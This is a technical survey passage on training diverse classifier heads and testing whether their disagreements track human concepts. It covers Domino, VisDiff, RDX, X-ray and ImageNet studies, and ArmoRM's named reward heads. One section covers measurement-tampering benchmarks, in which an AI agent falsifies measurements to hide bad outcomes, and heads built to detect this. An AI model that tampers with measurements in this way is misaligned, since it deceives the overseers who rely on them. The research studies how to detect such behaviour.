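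Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems where they knew which group of inputs the classifier did badly on. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For groups of natural images caused by a correlation between the label and another attribute, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 41% of cases, and the name was among its top ten phrases in 55%.

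For these correlation groups, however, the much simpler method of sorting images by true label and predicted label found the images better than Domino's clustering did. With two heads, this amounts to sorting disagreements by direction, which a user should do anyway. Clustering is therefore mostly worth trying when the images in one direction still seem to have little in common. The user then needs to check each cluster on all the images that fit its description, as in the earlier bamboo example.

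### Comparing features instead of images

The heads' weights can also suggest candidates. A concept bank is a list of named directions in the space of numbers that a network's body produces, such as a direction for "water". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses this idea to measure how strongly each concept is present in an image. If two linear heads have weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and a concept has direction $v$, moving an image's representation a distance $t$ along $v$ changes the difference between the heads' scores by

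$$t\,(w_A - w_B)\cdot v.$$

The user can calculate this for every concept in the bank, with $t$ set to how much the concept typically varies among the target images, then test the concepts with the largest effects. This takes very little computation, but it requires the body to represent each concept as a single direction. It can also miss concepts that matter only in combination. For the novelty head, brightening an image has opposite effects on waterbirds and landbirds, so an average direction for brightness might seem to have no effect.

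Sparse autoencoders don't require a list of concepts. They learn a large set of directions $d_k$, called features, such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the representation of each image. If $a_k(x)$ is the strength of feature $k$ in image $x$, the difference between two linear heads is approximately

$$s_A(x) - s_B(x) \approx \sum_k a_k(x)\,(w_A - w_B)\cdot d_k + \text{constant}.$$

Each term shows how much one feature contributes to the difference. The features have no names, so someone still has to describe the images in which each is active and test the description.

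Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, found that such features can be poor at revealing differences between two networks. They compared an early version of a digit classifier (94% accurate) with the final version (98% accurate). Features from sparse autoencoders and from matrix factorization, a related method, did not explain the difference. With matrix factorization, the example images for the two versions looked practically the same. The examples were the digits that activated each feature most strongly, which tend to be clear, while the versions differed mainly on ambiguous digits. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) also notes that these methods are not designed to contrast two representations. Diverse heads avoid part of the problem because they share one body and so one set of features. The choice of examples still matters,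 so it is better to show images from the disagreement set in which the feature is active.

Kondapaneni and colleagues propose a different method, RDX, which looks for groups of images that are close together in one network's representation but not in the other's. For each image $i$, it ranks all the other images by distance. If image $j$ has rank $D^A_{ij}$ in network A and $D^B_{ij}$ in network B, the difference is

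$$G_{ij} = \tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{D^A_{ij} - D^B_{ij}}{\min(D^A_{ij},\, D^B_{ij})}\right).$$

The division gives most weight to near neighbours. A change from rank 1 to rank 101 gives a value of −100, while a change from rank 500 to rank 600 gives −0.2. RDX then groups the images with strongly negative values and displays a small grid of images from each group.

To test RDX, Kondapaneni and colleagues represented bird photographs by their scores on 112 concepts, then made a second representation without "spotted wing". The grids from RDX showed that only the second representation mixed spotted and unspotted wings, while the grids from matrix factorization were unrelated to spots.

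RDX would suit the separate networks that D-BAT trains, but it cannot compare two DivDis heads by their shared representation, which is identical for both. Networks' representations may also differ without affecting their answers. In a comparison of two networks on photographs of maples, only some of the groups RDX found matched differences in classification. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) also compares networks, by matching the visual concepts found in each. Like RDX, it is most useful as a source of candidate concepts.

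### Calibrating with planted cues

The output of one of these procedures on real heads doesn't show how often the procedure is right. One way to estimate this is to run it on heads with a known cue. Eyuboglu and colleagues' 1,235 problems are a good example to follow. Some used trained classifiers, and others used simulated ones whose predictions came from a random number generator. A trained classifier may also do badly on groups that nobody planned, so a procedure that names one of these groups could be right but be marked wrong. In the simulated classifiers, by contrast, errors outside the planned group were random.

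Diverse heads are just as easy to simulate. For CelebA, a program could generate answers for one head that follows hair colour and another that follows lipstick, then change 10% of each head's answers at random. This takes no training, and the concepts to be found are known exactly. Trained heads are still necessary because they may blend concepts or make mistakes on difficult images. Before using a trained pair, the user should confirm that one head follows the planted cue by editing that cue in the images. Otherwise the procedure could fail because neither head learned the cue.

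The person running the procedure must not know which cue is present, or whether there is one. The language model's training data may include descriptions of Waterbirds, which could lead it to suggest "water background" for any puzzling collection of bird pictures, so a new cue is a better test than a famous one. The prompt should also call the answers X and Y to keep the model from guessing.

The user then runs the same procedure on the two controls suggested for human describers: shuffled disagreement sets and heads trained for the noise floor. The noise-floor heads are the more realistic control because their disagreements may cluster on blurred or crowded pictures.

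VisDiff scored close to 0% when Dunlap and colleagues shuffled the two sets completely, but this score counts only descriptions of the original difference, so it doesn't show how often VisDiff named some other difference that wasn't there. Truetsch and colleagues tried a one-step version in which a single model receives 100 images from each set and ranks its own descriptions. It still named the original difference in 35% of the shuffled pairs. They suggest that the model detected two kinds of image within the mixed sets and described the contrast between them. The same could easily happen with diverse heads, since Waterbirds photographs include both land and water backgrounds even when two heads disagree at random. Scoring each description separately on all the images helps prevent this mistake, if the procedure can reject every proposal.

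Suppose a user makes 40 pairs of heads with a planted cue and 40 meaningless pairs, and gets these invented results:

| Heads | Named the planted cue | Named something else | Named nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| Meaningless | – | 6 | 34 |

The procedure recovers 60% of the planted cues (95% interval about 45% to 74%) and names a concept for 15% of the meaningless pairs (about 7% to 29%). The reliability of a named concept also depends on how often real pairs of heads follow a concept. If half of them do, about 69% of the named concepts will be right, compared with 29% if only one pair in ten does.

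The recovery rate for planted cues probably overstates how well the method finds unanticipated concepts, because people can only plant cues they have thought of. It is therefore worth planting several kinds of cue, such as objects, colours, positions and textures, at several strengths, and reporting a separate rate for each.

### What the describing model cannot name

The biggest differences between rates are likely to come from the models that write and score the descriptions. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tested VisDiff on 57 pairs of sets of chest X-rays, with differences that radiologists had approved. VisDiff's top description scored under 2%. Shen and colleagues then replaced its models with ones trained on X-rays and made other improvements:

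| Version | Score of the top description | Best score anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 1.8% | 29% |
| With an X-ray captioner | 9.6% | 78% |
| With an X-ray scorer as well | 28.9% | 78% |
| Full RadDiff | 47.4% | 90% |

The captioner made it much more likely that the right description was on the list, but the general-purpose CLIP still rarely ranked it first. Changing the scorer tripled how often the right description ranked first, without changing how often it was on the list. Even the full version scored only 23% on the hardest pairs.

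In the example of a classifier that detects a chest drain instead of a collapsed lung, a general-purpose procedure might well miss the drain. RadDiff is more likely to find it, since it listed a greater variety of tubes and catheters as a difference between pneumonia patients who died in hospital and those who survived.

Dunlap and colleagues report that, even in ordinary pictures, CLIP often gives low scores to correct descriptions of position, such as "a plant to the left of the couch". Their benchmark has no differences in object position or size. In Armstrong's example of one digit above another, one head might rely on the top digit and another on the bottom digit. A language model could propose this difference, but CLIP might not be able to score it. Captions can also omit the relevant detail. BLIP-2 described cupcakes without distinguishing buttercream from fondant, so GPT-4 could not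 propose that difference.

Blind spots that the scorer shares with the heads are harder to notice because the result looks like a success. Dunlap and colleagues mention that CLIP can label an apple as an iPod if the apple has "iPod" written on it. In HappyFaces, CLIP might therefore give "a happy face" a high score because of the word written on the picture, and a head that relies on the word would appear to recognize smiles. Changing the word but not the face would expose the mistake, because the head would change its answer. A scorer that cannot recognize text, such as one trained only on the shapes of faces, would also help.

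Finally, a description can fit the images better than it fits the head's rule. When VisDiff compared birds with airplanes, it ranked "seagulls in flight" above "birds in flight", although the second description covers more of the set. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to a few images with unusually high scores. If a head followed birds in general, a user who accepted the top description would wrongly expect the head to treat a flying pigeon differently from a flying seagull. Testing the head on images that a description excludes, as well as on those it covers, is a simple way to check whether the description is too narrow.

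## How the tests fare outside constructed benchmarks

Almost all the evidence so far comes from data in which researchers planted a second concept or picked two concepts in advance. Natural data may not contain a second concept, and if it does, researchers may not have labeled it. Researchers have applied diverse heads and similar ensembles to medical images, falsified measurements and photographs in a thousand categories. How much these applications reveal about whether disagreement tracks human-interpretable concepts depends on what the researchers knew beforehand and what they measured. Often they measured only accuracy, which can rise even if no head follows a separate concept.

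### A lung disease and its treatment

Lee and colleagues used DivDis on CXR-14, a large collection of chest X-rays, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the label. Other researchers had already reported that X-rays in this collection show drains used to treat the condition. Lee and colleagues tested whether two heads would separate the appearance of the lung from the drain.

The test compared AUC, the same measure as AUROC, for patients with and without drains. The comparison included pseudo-labelling, which trains a network on its own predictions for unlabelled images:

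| Method | Accuracy | AUC, all | AUC, disease with drain | AUC, disease without drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.3% | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 89.8% | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis, chosen head | 93.4% | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the chosen head relies more on the lung. The direction of the change fits this, and the gain of 0.016 over pseudo-labelling is larger than the standard deviations, which are at most 0.007. But most of the difference between the two groups of patients remains, falling only from 0.187 with ordinary training to 0.165 with the DivDis head. The remaining difference doesn't prove that the head uses the drain, because untreated cases may be harder to see. The 5-point rise in accuracy is weaker evidence for their conclusion, since accuracy also depends on the score threshold for predicting pneumothorax,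 and the overall AUC rose by only 0.008.

The larger gap in the evidence is that Lee and colleagues report figures only for the chosen head. If the rejected head followed the drain, its AUC would be high for patients with drains and close to 0.5 for the others. But the reported figures could also come from two heads that both use a mix of lung and drain, one relying slightly more on the lung. Scoring the rejected head against the drain annotations would help to settle which is true, as would erasing the drain from some X-rays and, as a control, erasing a similar strip elsewhere in the chest.

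The experiment also used a lot of prior knowledge. The target data were a subset of the validation X-rays, half with a drain and half without. To build that subset, someone has to suspect the drain, find out which X-rays show one, and sample accordingly, so a user who didn't know about drains couldn't do it. Choosing between the heads then took 16 more labels.

Equal shares of drains are not even enough to give DivDis the mix rate that it presupposes. Let $p_d$ be the share of drain X-rays that show the disease and $p_n$ the share of the other X-rays that do. With equal numbers of each, the mix rate is

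$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p_d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_n.$$

Balancing the drain makes the presupposed mix rate 0.5, but the actual rate is 0.5 only if $p_d = p_n$. Doctors insert these drains to treat the disease, so $p_d$ is normally much higher. If $p_d$ were 0.9 and $p_n$ were 0.1 (invented figures), the mix rate would be 0.1. Correcting this would mean balancing the disease as well, which requires disease labels for the target X-rays. A user with both sets of labels could train a lung classifier and a drain classifier directly.

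Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images. The labelled and target images came from different hospitals. Nobody had named a second concept beforehand. They reported accuracy, which was 90.4% for DivDis and 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images.

This is a good result for tumour detection, but it could have arisen without a second concept. The penalty might discourage the network from relying on one hospital's staining or scanner, or one head might be better by chance. If the accuracies of two heads vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the better one is on average 2.8 points above their mean, so choosing between them with target labels helps even when their differences are meaningless. To test for a second concept, a user could compare the heads' disagreements with the noise floor and then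 show pathologists the images on which they disagree.

### Falsified measurements

In measurement tampering detection, both concepts are clear before training. An AI agent acts, and several measurements indicate whether the outcome was good. The measurements are always accurate in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones the agent may have falsified them to hide a bad outcome. Daniels and colleagues used the trusted examples as source data and the untrusted ones, without labels, as target data. One head could then learn "the outcome is good" and the other "all the measurements are positive".

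They ran ACE and DivDis on two existing benchmarks, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, using small language models. The test measured how well a head separates real positives from fake ones in a set with equal numbers of each. Since the measurements are positive in every test example, a head that tracked them perfectly would have an AUROC of about 0.5. A high score is direct evidence that a head uses something other than the measurements. The X-ray figures could not provide this kind of evidence for the drain.

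A method designed for this task scored highest on both benchmarks, with 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other. ACE came within 0.01 of it on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE clearly beat the two simpler baselines, a probe trained only on trusted data and a head that predicts whether all the measurements will be positive. DivDis also beat these baselines on both benchmarks but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories. All results are averages over eight random seeds.

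ACE and DivDis did not use contradictory measurements, so they might still work against an agent that never produces them. But ACE used other knowledge about the benchmark. The agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the two concepts can differ in only one direction, and Daniels and colleagues trained the ACE heads to disagree only in that direction. The same fact identifies which head to use, because the outcome head should be the one that predicts "bad" when the heads disagree. Fake positives also make up about 10% of the untrusted data, which matches ACE's lower bound of 0.1.

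DivDis is less suited to this structure. If a good outcome guarantees positive measurements, the two concepts cannot be statistically independent unless one gives every example the same label. The true pair of concepts therefore does not minimize the DivDis penalty at any mix rate, which may partly explain why ACE did better.

A high AUROC here doesn't show which of two concepts the successful head tracks. Among examples with positive measurements, "the outcome is good" and "nobody tampered" always give the same label, so a head that detects signs of tampering would score as well as one that detects the actual outcome. Either head would help to catch a dishonest agent. Telling them apart would require examples in which the agent tampers although the outcome is good, and the benchmarks contain none. A user could create some by adding harmless tampering to examples with good outcomes, then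 check whether the head's predictions change.

### When heads outnumber concepts

Extra DivDis heads brought no gain on Waterbirds-CC, even though natural data could support more than two readings of a label, which is a reason to train more heads. Benoit and colleagues found the same on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object. They trained on product photographs and clip art and used ordinary photographs as the new domain. DivDis's best head was 54.6% accurate with three heads and 53.1% with five, while D-BAT stayed at 62.6%.

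The constant D-BAT score shows that no later network beat the best earlier one, because D-BAT leaves its earlier networks unchanged as it adds more. The score was also constant on Waterbirds-CC, where D-BAT's best network averaged 57.1% with two, three, four and five networks. However, these figures measure accuracy on the intended label, so a fourth or fifth network could have followed some other human concept that nobody scored.

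With larger numbers, such as 64 heads, DivDis's accuracy dropped. A simple calculation suggests one reason to expect trouble when heads outnumber concepts. Take bird head A and background head B from the earlier example of 1,000 target images, half of them conflicting. A third head agrees with exactly one of them on each of the 500 conflicting images. On an aligned image it agrees with both if its answer is correct and with neither if it is wrong. If it is correct on $m$ of the 500 aligned images, its agreements with heads A and B add up to

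$$500 + 2m.$$

To be independent of both heads, the third head must agree with each on 500 images, so $m$ has to be 250. The penalty therefore pushes it to mislabel half of the aligned images. If the data contain a third concept that also fits the source labels, the head can follow that concept. Otherwise it has to memorize answers or react to something that the source data lack, as the novelty head does with brightness.

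Larger numbers also make inspection harder. With $K$ heads there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs to compare and, for two labels, $2^K$ possible patterns of answers to one image:

| Heads | Pairs | Answer patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 64 | 2,016 | about 18 billion billion |

Ten heads can produce 1,024 patterns. If all were equally common, the 1,199 images in the Waterbirds validation set would provide little more than one image for each. Most patterns would probably be much rarer than others, and a user might have to search many images to understand the rare ones.

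The number of human judgements needed also grows. Testing one rule took 47 independent judgements in the earlier calculation. On the same assumptions, testing a rule for each of 45 pairs, with a correction for 45 tests, takes about 102 judgements per pair, or 4,590 in total. Writing one rule for each of the ten heads instead requires ten tests of about 80 judgements each, or 800 in total. If the ten rules are accurate, they also predict where every pair will disagree.

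Grouping heads that give nearly the same answers can also reduce the number to inspect. If ten heads fall into three groups, inspecting one head from each leaves three pairs and eight patterns. But training that penalizes agreement makes such groups less likely, so grouping may help little when the method succeeds.

A different problem is that the number of directions in which two heads can disagree grows quickly with the number of labels. There are two directions with two labels, 4,160 with the 65 classes of Office-Home, and 999,000 with 1,000 classes. A user would have to concentrate on the most frequent directions or group the classes first.

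### Disagreement in a thousand classes

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, trained diverse ensembles on the 1.28 million labelled photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Their method, SED, needs no separate target data. It trains the models to disagree on difficult training images, using the weight

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar{\ell}^{\,2}},$$

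where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on image $n$ and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss in the batch. An image with a loss of 2 in a batch that averages 0.5 gets a weight of 8. Early in training, when the average might be 4, an image with a loss of 16 gets a weight of only 1, although its loss is also four times the average. Disagreement therefore counts for less until the models have learned the labels reasonably well. To save computing time, each training step compares only two randomly chosen models, and training changes only the last two layers.

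SED selects images for their difficulty, which removes the need to know a spurious attribute or collect target data. It also makes the disagreements harder to interpret, because difficult images can produce stable disagreement without any shared concept. Selecting difficult images also would not solve a complete spurious correlation. In Waterbirds-CC, every training image shows a bird on its usual background, so even the hardest images provide no way to separate bird type from background.

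To measure disagreement among many models at once, Rubinstein and colleagues use a score based on

$$\sum_c \max_m p^m_c(x),$$

where $p^m_c(x)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to class $c$. When every model is certain, this is the number of different answers. Five models that agree give 1, and five that all differ give 5. The score avoids comparing every pair, but it doesn't show which models disagree or why.

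To see what the disagreements meant, the researchers displayed the five images with the highest disagreement scores and the five with the lowest from ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic versions of ImageNet objects. One of the most disputed images was a drawing labeled "cowboy hat" that could also reasonably be labeled "comic book". A person can easily recognize this ambiguity, but it is only one example. Showing that a model classifies by artistic style would require tabulating its answers to many images by object and by style.

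On ImageNet-R, averaging five SED models gave 48.7% accuracy, compared with 44.7% for a single model. This improvement seems to come mainly from combining the models, because the best individual SED model was only about as good as the best model from ordinary ensembles. If training had led one model to a more reliable concept, that model should have been clearly more accurate.

Disagreement can be useful without a plausible concept behind it, and one version of SED is an extreme example. Its five models gave an average of 5.00 different answers, the maximum, on ordinary ImageNet photographs. At most one of five different answers can be right, so the models' average accuracy could not exceed 20%, and the reported accuracy was 1.0%. Yet this version was the best method tested for distinguishing ordinary photographs from corrupted ones, with an AUROC of 0.894 for the strongest corruption. A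 milder version kept 82.9% accuracy and gave an average of 1.36 different answers.

More recently, Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026) took a trained network, inserted layers that rescale and shift its features, and used an evolutionary search to find settings that changed its answers but kept its accuracy. They found several accurate models that behaved differently on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. The search produced about as much diversity as training new networks, with less computation.

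Two models that are each right on 95% of labelled test images can disagree on at most 10% of them, and wherever they disagree, at least one is wrong. Two pneumonia models might disagree because they use different signs of the disease, or only because some X-rays are hard to read. The amount of diversity that Eerlings and colleagues measured does not show which explanation is right, so each pair of models would need the same tests as a pair of diverse heads.

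### Heads that already have names

Some networks have heads that are named from the start, so we can check whether each name describes what its head does. ArmoRM is a reward model, a network that scores a language model's responses so that training can favour the better ones. It has 19 heads, with names such as "helpfulness", "safety" and "verbosity", and another small network combines their scores. The heads were trained on ratings of these qualities rather than with a penalty on agreement.

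An informal analysis posted on a forum in 2026 compared each head's scores with people's choices between two responses. It counted a head as valid if it agreed with at least 65% of the choices and passed a statistical test. Only the readability head met both criteria on 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful or the less harmful response. By comparison, 17 heads met them on the RewardBench dataset and 18 on HelpSteer2.

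Overall preference is the wrong standard for many of these heads, so the poor result on hh-rlhf does not show that their names are wrong. The verbosity head agreed with only 39% of the 800 choices, but people often prefer the shorter response, and even a perfect measure of verbosity would disagree with those choices. The helpfulness head agreed with 43%. Some of the choices may have been about harm, and a refusal can be the less harmful response without being helpful.

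A better test used pairs from HelpSteer2 whose ratings differed a lot on one quality and little on the others. The verbosity head gave the higher score to the more verbose response in 95% of 200 pairs. These pairs serve the same purpose as images in which bird and background conflict, because they mostly isolate one concept. Tests of diverse heads need such data too, and a low score on other data may reflect the choice of inputs more than the head.

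A head should also match its own concept better than the other heads do. On 200 pairs chosen for a difference in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time, the safety head 71% and the engagement head 72%. The gap between the helpfulness and engagement heads is only ten pairs and could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that the helpfulness head measures helpfulness better than the other two. The scores of the helpfulness and correctness heads were also almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.94 across 1,600 responses. Penalizing agreement between heads would discourage this duplication, but the heads might then differ in some meaningless way.

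ArmoRM's test methods carry over to diverse heads better than its successes do. Its verbosity head learned from verbosity ratings, so the head's 95% is not evidence that heads trained to disagree will learn human concepts without such ratings. If a user names a diverse head "background" after looking at its disagreements, that name needs at least as much testing as ArmoRM's labels, because the head was not trained on background ratings.
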